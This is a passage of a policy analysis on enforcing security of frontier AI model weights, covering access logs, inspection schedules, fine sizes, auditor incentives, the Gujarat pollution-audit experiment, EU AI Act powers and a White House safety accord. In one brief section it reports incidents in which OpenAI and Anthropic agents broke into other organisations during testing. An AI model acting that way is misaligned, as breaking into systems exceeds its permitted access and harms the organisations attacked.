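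Neither discounts nor confidentiality will help if the lab has no record of what happened. A regulator can require labs to log every access to the weights, keep the logs for a set time and store a copy where the staff who use the weights cannot alter it. An inspector can check this before any breach occurs, and the regulator can penalize a lab for missing logs whether or not anyone has stolen anything. The penalty only has to exceed what the lab saves by not looking. In the example with a $2 billion fine, the lab saves $28 million a year plus the cost of the logging, and a large lab could easily pay a penalty just above that.

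How long labs should keep their logs depends on how long intruders stay hidden. In Google's espionage cases, intruders stayed hidden for 393 days on average, and by then a lab that deleted its logs after 90 days would have lost the record of how they got in. Logs also help an auditor tell whether a lab hid a breach or didn't know about it. If the logs show that an engineer opened an alert about a large transfer of weights in March, and the lab had reported nothing by June, it will be hard for the lab to claim it didn't know.

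Arlen and Kraakman noted that courts find it much easier to judge durable equipment, such as cameras and tape recorders, than the effort of watching for wrongdoing. An inspector can confirm within a day that a lab keeps logs, but the lab may never read them. A regulator could occasionally plant harmless signs of an intrusion and see how long the lab takes to report them. It could also require a written factual account of each serious breach and guarantee that private plaintiffs cannot use the account in court. Lawyers would then have less reason to keep investigators from writing down their findings, though victims would lose a source of evidence.

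## Setting the frequency of inspections and the penalty for failing them

An inspector can check a lab's logs and many of its other precautions before anyone has stolen anything. A regulator can therefore use an effort-based penalty, a fine that a lab owes when an inspection finds its security below the required level. This fine can be far smaller than a fine for a breach and still make the lab take care. But it works only as well as the inspections do, and inspectors make mistakes and see only part of what a lab does.

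### Why a smaller fine is enough

The example lab, whose numbers are illustrative, saves $450 million a year if it spends the $150 million it would choose on its own instead of meeting a standard equivalent to $750 million of security effort. Let p be the yearly chance that an inspector catches the shortfall and F the fine, in millions of dollars. The lab complies when

pF ≥ 450.

With a fine of $2 billion, close to the EU maximum for a large lab, the yearly chance of catching a shortfall, p, has to be at least 22.5%. If every inspection reveals a shortfall, an average of one visit every four or five years is enough. If inspections reveal only 60% of shortfalls, the yearly chance of a visit has to be at least 37.5%.

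When the same $2 billion fine depended on a breach, it added only $19 million to the lab's security effort, because carelessness raised the yearly chance of a fine by 1.5 percentage points. A failed inspection can lead to a fine without a thief first having to attack, succeed and be noticed.

The inspector cannot verify $750 million of security effort from a budget, because that effort includes lost research time. In practice, the standard would be a set of precautions that a lab could maintain only with about that much effort. A lab might skip a few of them, but the table shows that it gains much less from a small shortfall than from a large one.

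| Example lab's security effort (illustrative) | Yearly saving from falling short | Chance of catching it needed with a $2 billion fine | Fine needed if the chance is 22.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million | $450 million | 22.5% | $2 billion |
| $300 million | $386 million | 19.3% | $1.7 billion |
| $450 million | $270 million | 13.5% | $1.2 billion |
| $600 million | $138 million | 6.9% | $615 million |
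| $700 million | $47 million | 2.3% | $207 million |

Inspectors can therefore miss most small shortfalls without much harm. Their task is also easier if partial security does nothing to stop a state. On the threshold curve, the public needs about $1,013 million of effort, but the lab saves only $219 million by making no effort, because strong security also protects its own business, so an 11% chance of being caught is enough to deter it.

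American penalties are too small even for this purpose. At California's maximum of $1 million per violation, an inspector would have to find 450 violations every year. A bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced in September 2026 would create an AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce and allow larger penalties, up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). A violation that lasted all year would cost a lab $91 million, so five such violations would cancel the example lab's saving if the board was certain to find them.

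In the formula, doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling the chance of catching a shortfall, but real companies may respond differently to the two changes. *Regulation enforcement* used data on American mines from 2004 to 2009 to separate the effects of penalties and inspections. Mines did not become safer when penalties rose while inspections stayed the same, but they had significantly fewer accidents once inspections increased as well. Mines differ greatly from frontier labs, but the result is a reason to be wary of relying on large fines and few inspections.

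### When a careful lab fails the test

The calculation so far assumes that inspectors never condemn a careful lab. If they sometimes do, let p₀ be the yearly chance that the careless lab fails and p₁ the chance that the careful lab fails. The lab now complies when

(p₀ − p₁)F ≥ 450.

A $2 billion fine gives labs enough reason to improve their security only if a careless lab is at least 22.5 percentage points more likely to fail the inspection than a careful one. If half of all labs fail regardless of effort, even a larger fine gives them no reason to improve.

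A penetration test is a noisy measure of this kind, because a careful lab may still have one hole that the testers find. Suppose, for illustration, that careless labs fail 80% of tests and careful labs fail 30%. The gap is 50 points, so the regulator has to test the example lab with a probability of 45% each year. A careful lab will then fail in 13.5% of years and pay an average of $270 million a year in undeserved fines, which is more than a third of what it spends on security.

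Raising the fine doesn't reduce the amount the careful lab should expect to pay in undeserved fines. Doubling it to $4 billion would let the regulator test half as often, but each undeserved fine would also be twice as large, so the expected total would still be $270 million.

Officials would probably also struggle to defend the rule for long. If it works, every lab is careful, so any lab that fails an inspection is a careful one. The regulator would have to keep fining companies it had good reason to think innocent, because labs would become careless again if it stopped.

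Regulators can avoid the problem by treating a failed test as a reason to look closer. Suppose a deep inspection, in which a team spends weeks inside the lab reading logs and questioning staff, catches 90% of careless labs and wrongly flags 2% of careful ones. The next table compares three ways of giving the example lab just enough reason to comply.

| Rule (illustrative, $2 billion fine) | Yearly chance of a penetration test | Yearly chance of a deep inspection for a careful lab | Undeserved fines a careful lab expects each year |
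|---|---|---|---|
| Fine every failed test | 45% | None | $270 million |
| Deep inspections at random, no tests | None | 26% | $10 million |
| Deep inspection only after a failed test | 32% | 9% | $4 million |

Testing first also saves inspectors' time, since a careful lab undergoes a deep inspection about once every eleven years instead of every four. The figures are based on the assumption that errors in the test and the inspection are unrelated. They may be related, because a careful lab could fail both over an old flaw that its security team lacked the skill to fix. But even if the deep inspection wrongly failed 20% of the careful labs that had failed a test, undeserved fines would total only about $41 million a year.

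A deep inspection can reveal more about a lab's effort than the test can, because inspectors can look at what the staff did. If the testers got in through an old server, the inspectors can find out whether anyone had reported it and whether a manager had put off the repair. When no fine depends directly on the test, the lab also has less reason to obstruct the testers and more reason to learn from them.

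### What inspectors do not measure

Even an accurate inspection can make security worse in the places it doesn't cover. This is the multitasking problem from Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 paper. Someone with several tasks divides effort among them until a little more on any one brings the same benefit, so a higher reward for one task draws effort from the others. In their best-known example, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores spends less time on curiosity and creative thinking because no test measures them. They concluded that when an important task can't be measured, it can be best to weaken the rewards for measurable tasks, or even to pay a fixed wage.

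Some parts of a lab's security are also easier to measure than others. In a documented access review, managers confirm every few months which employees still need access to which files, and sign a form. An inspector can count the forms, but a lab could complete every review on time and still approve nearly everybody. It is much harder to measure whether the lab makes researchers put up with inconvenience, for example by refusing to let them copy weights to a faster machine the night before a deadline.

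To see how large the effect could be, suppose that the example lab spends a on measured controls and b on unmeasured ones (in millions of dollars), and that its chance of a breach is

S(a, b) = 0.4 / √[(1 + 0.04a)(1 + 0.04b)].

With an even split, this gives the same results as the original curve. Without regulation, the lab spends $75 million on each kind of control. Suppose a regulator wants $750 million of effort but can count only the measured controls, so it requires the lab to spend $750 million on those. They reduce the lab's risk, which makes the unmeasured controls less valuable to the lab, so it cuts its spending on them from $75 million to about $26 million. The lab's total effort is about $776 million, more than the public needs, but its chance of a breach is 5.1%, about twice the 2.4% it would have had if it had split the same money evenly.

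That is still better than the 10% risk without regulation, so the problem is a reason to avoid pushing hard on a partial measure, not a reason to give up inspections. A requirement of 375 would reduce the risk to 6.3% for a total effort of $413 million. The extra $362 million of effort under the stricter rule barely pays for itself, even when everyone's losses are counted.

A regulator would do better to measure the neglected controls, even roughly. An inspector could ask for an ordinary researcher's account and see how close they can get to the model weights. Penetration tests also help, because an intruder will exploit the weakest control whether or not it appears on a checklist. A test is a noisier measure than a count of signed forms, but it covers more of what the public cares about.

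### Choosing when to inspect

If the example lab knows that inspectors come every June, it can meet the standard in June alone. One month of compliance costs about $37.5 million net, compared with $450 million for the whole year. A higher fine makes no difference, because the lab always passes. Scheduled visits are useful for checking precautions that take a long time to build and would be expensive to remove, such as a separate network for the weights, but they are nearly useless for checking daily work, such as who reads the alerts on an ordinary Sunday.

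Random visits give the lab the same incentive all year, provided that a recent visit doesn't make the next one less likely. If a regulator promised one surprise inspection in every four-year period, a lab inspected in the first year could neglect security for the other three. The regulator also has to keep inspecting when it finds no violations. When every lab complies, inspections look like a waste of money, and cutting their budget would do no visible damage for some time. A legislature could guard against such cuts by writing a minimum frequency into the law.

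A history-based scheme inspects companies more often if they have failed before. The economist Winston Harrington proposed the standard model in 1988 to explain a puzzle about pollution. As *Regulatory dealing* summarises it, the US Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued the violators it found, and the expected penalties were small compared with the cost of compliance, yet firms complied much of the time. (*Regulatory dealing* offers a rival explanation, in which the agency tolerates some violations to get more compliance elsewhere.)

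Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, set out how Harrington's model works:

1. The regulator puts each firm in a lenient group, with few inspections and small fines, or a strict group, with more inspections and larger fines.
2. A firm that fails an inspection in the lenient group moves to the strict one.
3. A firm that passes an inspection in the strict group has some chance of returning to the lenient one.

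Firms with low compliance costs always comply, and firms with very high costs never do. Those in between violate the rules while in the lenient group but comply in the strict group. They comply there even if it costs them more than the fine they expect, because they want to return to the lenient group, an effect economists call leverage.

Cason and Gangadharan tested the model on 114 students at Purdue University, who repeatedly chose whether to comply. In the most relevant version, complying cost 200 experimental dollars and the expected fine in the strict group was only 150, but a student who passed an inspection in that group had a 90% chance of returning to the lenient one. Students complied 63% of the time in the strict group and 11% of the time in the lenient group, while the model predicted 100% and zero. Leverage increased compliance, but by less than the model predicted.

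In a version for the example lab, the chance of inspection is 5% a year in the lenient group and 15% in the strict one. The fine is $2 billion in both groups, one clean inspection returns the lab to the lenient group, and the interest rate is 10%. In the strict group, the expected fine for being careless is $300 million, which is less than the $450 million the lab would save, but it complies anyway to get back to the lenient group. The regulator needs only a third as many inspections as under the 22.5% rule. However, the lab is careful in only about one year out of four, and its average chance of a breach is 8.1%.

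That bargain suits model weights badly, because a thief needs only one careless year and nobody can take back a stolen copy. It may suit pollution, where the total over many firms and years matters. *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) shows that a regulator can reduce inspections further by moving firms into the strict group at random, but firms outside that group still have little reason to comply. A regulator of AI labs should probably keep every lab's chance of inspection at 22.5% or more and use a bad record only to raise it.

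Bad records should also expire. Cason and Gangadharan note that adding a third group, which habitual offenders can never leave, can greatly reduce violations in theory. But if inspectors sometimes condemn compliant firms, every firm eventually enters that group. With the 45% testing rate above, a careful lab would fail a test for the second time after about 15 years on average.

A regulator can also use a lab's history by checking earlier years. Cason and Gangadharan describe tax experiments in which people complied more when an auditor who caught them went on to check earlier years than when the auditor checked later ones. Environmental inspectors usually can't check earlier years because they can't measure past emissions, but a lab's logs make such checks possible. If the law allowed a separate $2 billion fine for each year of neglect, and inspectors could reliably judge the current year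 and the two before it, a yearly inspection chance of about 8% would be enough for the example lab.

Finally, a regulator can inspect in response to signs of trouble. Mookherjee and Png (1992), in *Monitoring vis-a-vis Investigation in Enforcement of Law*, distinguish monitoring, which happens before the regulator knows how serious an offence is, from investigation, which can depend on its severity. They advise deterring small offences by monitoring alone, with fines that rise with severity. For large offences, the regulator should set the maximum fine and vary how often it investigates. For AI labs, failures found on random visits could bring the graduated fines in the first table, while a failed penetration test or a whistleblower's report that nobody reads the security alerts could trigger a deep inspection with the full $2 billion at stake.

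### Letting labs choose how to be regulated

All of these schedules assume that the regulator knows roughly what security costs each lab. In March 2026, the Harvard economist Roland Fryer argued in *The Economics of Regulating AI* that a regulator often can't observe a company's true costs, motives or daily behaviour, and that the company takes advantage of this. He suggested that companies could reveal such things by choosing from a menu of regulatory tracks. One would offer lighter rules to companies that give a certified auditor full access. The other would require no such access but would make the company strictly liable, with penalties that match the harm to society.

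Insurers use the same idea when they offer a cheaper policy with a large excess, which appeals mainly to people who expect few accidents. In Fryer's menu, a safe company should lose little by accepting an audit, while a company with something to hide should choose liability to avoid one. The regulator then learns from each company's choice whether it is safe.

With a legal cap on fines, the example lab would not sort itself this way. Under strict liability with a $2 billion cap and a 20% chance of detection, its total private cost is about $388 million a year, compared with $800 million on the audited track if it meets the standard. Even a lab that would pass the audit easily would choose liability, so the regulator would learn nothing from its choice. The lab would prefer the audited track only if the fine for a breach exceeded about $35 billion.

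If the fine were large enough, the menu would help with hidden information, such as how good a lab's systems are, but hidden action would remain a problem on both tracks. A lab on the audited track would still decide every day how hard to work on security, and the auditor would still have to make a careless lab at least 22.5 percentage points more likely than a careful one to be fined $2 billion. Lighter rules could make that harder. A lab on the liability track would take enough care only if it could pay the fine and expected the regulator to discover a breach. Labs may also choose the wrong track, since they often can't predict what stricter security will cost them.

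A narrower menu could still be useful. A regulator could let each lab choose between giving very few people access to its model weights, with occasional inspections, and giving many people access, with inspectors present most of the time. Each lab would choose the cheaper option using knowledge of its own costs that the regulator lacks, and neither option would let it pay for permission to be careless.

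### What regulators can inspect now

The European Commission has the strongest powers over frontier labs. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, its AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model either to check compliance when the company's written answers are insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint outside experts, demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a company that refuses.

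Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the access can extend to the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and everything the company's own employees can reach. The Commission can also require a lab to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. If a risk is urgent, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. Before fining a company, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. These rules took effect on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

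Lawmakers wrote these powers mainly for evaluating models, and the powers only partly suit security inspections. An evaluator with the same access as an employee could check how easily an ordinary researcher can copy the weights, which is among the most useful things to know. But neither Article 92 nor the regulation's list of kinds of access mentions entering a lab's offices, where an inspector could question night-shift staff.

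The Commission has so far used only its mildest power, which is to request information. It sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills counted more than 30 recipients. The Commission also asked companies with the most capable models about their duties under Article 55, which include cybersecurity.

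In October the AI Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents broke into other organisations. It had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). By late November the Commission had asked for more information, including how the companies had changed their security practices, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

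In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had only sent requests for information. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to open that month or in January. Both incidents happened during testing, and the AI Act exempts research, so legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers them. If the exemption is broad, the Commission may also have no standard on weight theft to enforce for a powerful model that a lab uses only internally.

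Besides fining a lab, the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall its models in extreme cases, a spokesman said in September (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). If a lab with annual revenue of $68 billion earned a quarter of it in Europe (an illustrative share), being off the European market for about six weeks would cost it as much in revenue as the maximum fine. The Commission might hesitate to withdraw a model, since European customers would lose access to it.

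American regulators have much less, and neither California nor New York inspects labs regularly. Under the strictest regime that Mitch and colleagues outlined, labs would register their models and submit security plans. A new institute in the Department of Commerce would approve the plans, inspect labs in person and suspend a lab's operations if penalties failed. The regime would need an act of Congress. Mitch and colleagues rated it the best of their options for stopping hostile states and the most burdensome for companies.

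### Objections to inspection

Critics often say that security standards go out of date. Suppose that attackers improve until each dollar of the example lab's security effort does half as much (α falls from 0.02 to 0.01). A lab that still meets the old $750 million standard would pass every inspection, but its chance of a breach would be 4.7% instead of 2.5%, and the public would need about $1,030 million of effort. Penetration tests go out of date more slowly than checklists because good testers use current methods, so a regulator can write part of the standard as attacks that the lab must withstand.

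In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments set the goals and license private regulators, and that companies be required to buy regulatory services from one of them. Competition should encourage the private regulators to develop better methods, and the system could also relieve a shortage of government experts. But each lab would choose and pay its own regulator, which would give that regulator a reason to be lenient.

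The EU unit responsible for evaluating models is short of staff. It had 36 people in July 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Uuk described an open letter to EU leaders complaining that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and asking for the capacity to verify them.

The skill of the regulator's staff may matter more than their number. With the test-first rule above, a regulator of twelve careful labs would need about four penetration tests and one deep inspection a year. A unit of 36 could manage that if enough of them knew how to attack and defend a frontier lab, but the labs want the same people and can probably pay them more. Outside experts can fill some of the gap. The Commission must check whether a prospective expert has had contracts with any provider in the previous 12 months, which is sensible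 but will rule out some of the best candidates.

The most serious objection to inspection is that inspectors become targets. A spy who gets into the regulator might reach several labs at once, and a thief could learn where to look from even a written report of a penetration test. For the example lab, raising effort from $150 million to $750 million saves society $1.8 billion a year, and each percentage point of added breach risk costs $320 million. Inspection would do more harm than good if it raised the lab's yearly chance of a breach by more than about 5.6 points. A well-run inspectorate should add far less risk than that, but one that kept copies of several labs' weights on an ordinary government network might add more.

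Inspectors can avoid most of this danger by working inside the lab, on the lab's machines, and never taking a copy of the weights. The European Commission's regulation requires outside experts to maintain appropriate security protocols. But the Commission can also switch off a lab's logging, and a thief who stole an evaluator's account could then copy the weights without leaving a record at the lab. The Commission has a legitimate reason for this power, since a lab that can watch an evaluation may learn how to pass the next one. The Commission could protect both the weights and the evaluations by sending the logs to a separate body that neither the lab nor the evaluators control.

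## Choosing, paying and checking the auditors

A regulator with few inspectors can let private auditors do much of the inspecting, as regulators already do for company accounts, food safety and pollution. But an auditor's diligence is as hard to observe as a lab's. A superficial audit of a careful lab can produce the same favourable report as a thorough audit. Auditors also have a reason to be lenient, because in most of these markets the company being audited chooses and pays them.

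### What it takes to keep an auditor honest

Suppose that an auditor finds the example lab, whose numbers are illustrative, well below the required standard. If the auditor reports this, the lab will hire someone else next time, and the auditor will lose B in future fees. If the auditor reports that all is well, there is a chance r that a recheck exposes the false report, and the penalty for that is P. Honesty pays when

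rP > B.

If B is $20 million and the regulator rechecks one audit in ten, the penalty has to exceed $200 million, assuming every recheck finds the truth. If only half do, it has to exceed $400 million. Because there are so few frontier labs, a harsh report might also put off the auditor's other clients. Losing two more contracts of the same size would triple the necessary penalty.

A specialist audit firm may be unable to pay a $200 million fine. The regulator could bar it from future audits instead, but a firm that expects to earn $100 million from all its future work on AI labs would lose no more than that from a ban. The regulator would then have to recheck more than one audit in five.

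An auditor can also avoid learning the truth. If a thorough audit costs $4 million more than a superficial one and half of all labs fall short, the penalty for a false report has to be about $280 million to make the auditor do the thorough one. If only one lab in fifty falls short, the penalty has to be about $2.2 billion, because a favourable report will nearly always be correct even if the auditor hasn't checked. Auditors therefore have less reason to check when labs behave better. The regulator can solve this by having recheckers examine the auditor's work as well as the conclusion. They can see from the files whether anyone tested the accounts or questioned the night staff. If they recheck one audit in ten, a separate penalty of $40 million for skipped work is enough, however few labs fall short.

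The lab may also offer the auditor more than future fees. The example lab saves $450 million a year by neglecting security. If a false report has a 10% chance of being rechecked, and a recheck would lead to a $2 billion fine, the report is still worth $250 million a year to the lab. The lab could share some of that with the auditor through a generous consulting contract.

| Chance that a recheck exposes a false report (illustrative) | Penalty needed if only future fees are at stake | Penalty needed if the lab can also pay secretly |
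|---|---|---|
| 5% | $400 million | $7.4 billion |
| 10% | $200 million | $2.7 billion |
| 20% | $100 million | $350 million |
| 22.5% | $89 million | $89 million |
| 50% | $40 million | $40 million |

At a recheck rate of 22.5%, the lab gains nothing from bribing its auditor, because rechecks that frequent make it comply even if the auditor is corrupt. For twelve companies, that means about three rechecks a year, which is much easier to arrange than a penalty of several billion dollars.

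### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a reform of this kind in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution control board. Audit teams needed technical qualifications, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

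The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half of them, chosen at random, spent two years under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to recheck 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
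4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also rechecked some plants that were still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Those auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. In the rechecks, 59% of readings were over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

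The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from a better choice of firms. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new rules put 39% of particle readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

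About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues found this unsurprising, because the board reserves its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group also raised the estimate, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the highest readings are capped.

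Each plant received the whole package, so the experiment couldn't show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay mattered, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They expected the parts to work best together. If auditors were rechecked but not randomly assigned, for example, they would still profit from a reputation for leniency.

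### What carries over to AI labs

Gujarat's old system had most of the safeguards people usually propose for auditors, including qualifications, rotation and the threat of losing a licence. These achieved little while plants chose their own auditors and nobody rechecked the readings. The same could easily happen with AI labs. A regulator could watch for one warning sign that also appeared in Gujarat, an audit priced below the cost of the work it is supposed to involve.

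The plants' response may be harder to reproduce. They had good reason to fear an honest report because the board had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of them in the year before the study. An honest report on a lab's security will do little to change the lab's behavior if the worst consequence is a $1 million fine.

Another difficulty is that far fewer people are qualified to audit a frontier lab than to audit an industrial plant in Gujarat. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and each could audit many plants. An auditor who examines one or two labs a year also produces too few results for accuracy pay to work well, because a single lucky or unlucky recheck would decide the bonus.

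The biggest difference is that security has no equivalent of a pollution reading. An engineer can return to the same chimney ten days later and measure the same thing, but two competent auditors may disagree in good faith about whether a lab gives too many people access to its weights. Someone rechecking an audit can still repeat its factual parts by counting the accounts that can copy the weights, measuring from the logs how long alerts go unread, and finding out what an ordinary researcher's account can access.

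A regulator could also test auditors by planting security flaws for them to find. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012), in which a principal secretly changes something at random and checks whether the monitor reports it. In a lab, the change could be adding a badly protected file that looks like model weights but contains nothing of value. Suppose a thorough auditor has a 90% chance of finding each decoy and a superficial one has a 20% chance. If auditors had to find at least three of five decoys to pass, a thorough auditor would fail less than 1% of the time and a superficial one would pass about 6% of the time. This would distinguish the two much more reliably than waiting for a breach. To keep the lab from telling the auditor where the decoys are, the regulator would need help from a very few employees who could keep the secret.

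### The White House Accord

The largest American labs are about to hire auditors on much looser terms. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, is only two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarised its four commitments:

1. Each company sets up internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks among others, and makes sure that its models do not break into other systems.
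2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The White House then published five deadlines, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

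| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

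The companies therefore must hire auditors a month before they must settle the minimum standards, which they write themselves. As Stan pointed out, the auditors have no deadline to finish. The companies also face no penalty for missing a date. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quoted a Semafor report that called the accord "nonbinding", while Trump told reporters that it was morally binding. But the signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

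These audits do not appear to cover protection against the theft of model weights. In webindia123's detailed account of the text, none of the four commitments mentions stolen weights. The account describes cybersecurity as something a model might threaten, and the external auditor assesses the controls on models. The December statement is no broader. The companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A lab could therefore meet every deadline without letting an auditor see who can copy its weights. A company could ask for a wider audit, but labs with weak security have the least reason to do so.

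Avani Desai, the CEO of Schellman, complained in *Fortune* (2026) that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the commitment with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that it left out the main risks. Desai wanted minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, published methods and independent review of the auditors' work.

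Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, as the article disclosed. Strict qualification rules would bring her company business and keep out cheaper competitors. Another professional auditor asked for similar rules in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that they protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both have an obvious interest in the outcome, but Gujarat's audit market did have this problem, with prices too low to pay for the work. Gujarat's experience also suggests that qualifications, the part of Desai's list most useful to established firms, would achieve the least on their own.

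### What a fuller audit would involve

Eight months before the accord, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed a more detailed plan in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Outside experts would verify labs' claims about safety and security, using secure access to unpublished information. They would cover four kinds of risk, one of which was information security, including model theft. Audits would also cover the whole company, because a model can cause harm even if the lab never releases it.

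Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1, which matches the best current practice, as a starting point for frontier AI in general, and set level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Level 2 requires more access to private information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the organisation. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

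The difference between assurance levels 1 and 2 matters a great deal when effort is hidden, because a lab that decides what its auditor sees can show its best-run systems and leave out contractor accounts that nobody has reviewed for months. Brundage and colleagues would give auditors access to model internals, training processes, records of company decision-making, and staff interviews, with the depth depending on the assurance level. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the lab's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. An audit's conclusions would lapse when the facts behind them changed, and a serious incident would trigger a new review.

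The December 2026 security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic were not audits by this definition, because the assessors had worked from outside the companies, as Anthropic objected.

The proposed independence rules address several ways a lab could reward a lenient auditor. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and people moving between labs and audit firms, in either direction, would have to observe a waiting period. Standard contract terms would make it harder for labs to shop for a lenient auditor. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" could withdraw an audit firm's accreditation under government-approved standards. It would be modeled on the body that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since 2002.

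Who should pay the auditors is still an open question. Brundage and colleagues called for urgent work on making auditors less dependent on the companies they examine, but did not make a particular payment method one of their main recommendations. As long as that dependence remains, the auditor of auditors has to outweigh the $20 million in the honesty condition. Several of the people behind the proposal also work for organisations that evaluate, certify or insure AI systems, so they have an interest in a larger audit market.

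### Three ways to appoint auditors

The accord lets each lab choose its own auditor. This is quick, needs no new law and lets the lab pick people who have the right skills and whom it trusts with its secrets. Engineers may also tell more in interviews to an auditor they respect. But the auditor's future income then depends on the lab. A non-renewable term of, say, five years, with dismissal only with the regulator's consent, would reduce this problem. The auditor could still hope for work from other labs, however, and Gujarat's three-year limit did not stop auditors there from building a reputation for leniency.

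Under a pool system, a public body approves a list of auditors, assigns one to each lab and pays them from a levy on the labs. A harsh report then costs the auditor nothing in future fees, so even a modest penalty keeps the auditor honest unless the lab secretly pays the auditor. This is the closest of the three to the system that worked in Gujarat, but a shortage of auditors could make it unworkable. If there were four qualified firms and six labs, and each firm had a 50% chance of a conflict of interest with any given lab, perhaps because it had recently advised the lab or one of its rivals, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one lab had no eligible auditor. Labs would also object to giving a firm they distrust access to their most sensitive systems. A regulator could let each lab refuse one firm, but a lab would probably refuse the toughest one.

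Government employees don't depend on fees. They could use classified intelligence about the attackers and, if the law allowed, enter a lab without its consent. Brundage and colleagues advised against relying on governments alone, because governments may lack the expertise, staff and speed. Officials on a fixed salary aren't necessarily diligent either. Gujarat's High Court introduced private audits in 1996 because the pollution board's own inspections seemed to be failing. A government may also have mixed motives if it depends on a lab's models for defence or wants the lab to stay ahead of China. Officials who hope for a job at a lab could be as lenient as private auditors.

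The best arrangement is probably for assigned private auditors to do the regular audits and a small government team to recheck some of them. The government would need only enough experts for about three rechecks a year, and the private firms would supply most of the labour. If an audit cost $10 million and a recheck $5 million (both illustrative), twelve audits and three rechecks would cost $135 million a year, or about $11 million per company. The recheckers should never compete with the auditors for work. The engineers who did the rechecks in Gujarat did not, because their colleges audited a different class of plant.

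Congress or a state would have to pass a law to create such a pool, and by then the six companies will have chosen their own auditors. Rechecks could start much sooner. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and at one of those meetings they could add protection against theft to the audits and agree to let a government team see the auditors' files. Trump said in September that he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A board that size could handle three rechecks a year if its members knew how to break into a lab.

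## Judging what certificates and public statements prove

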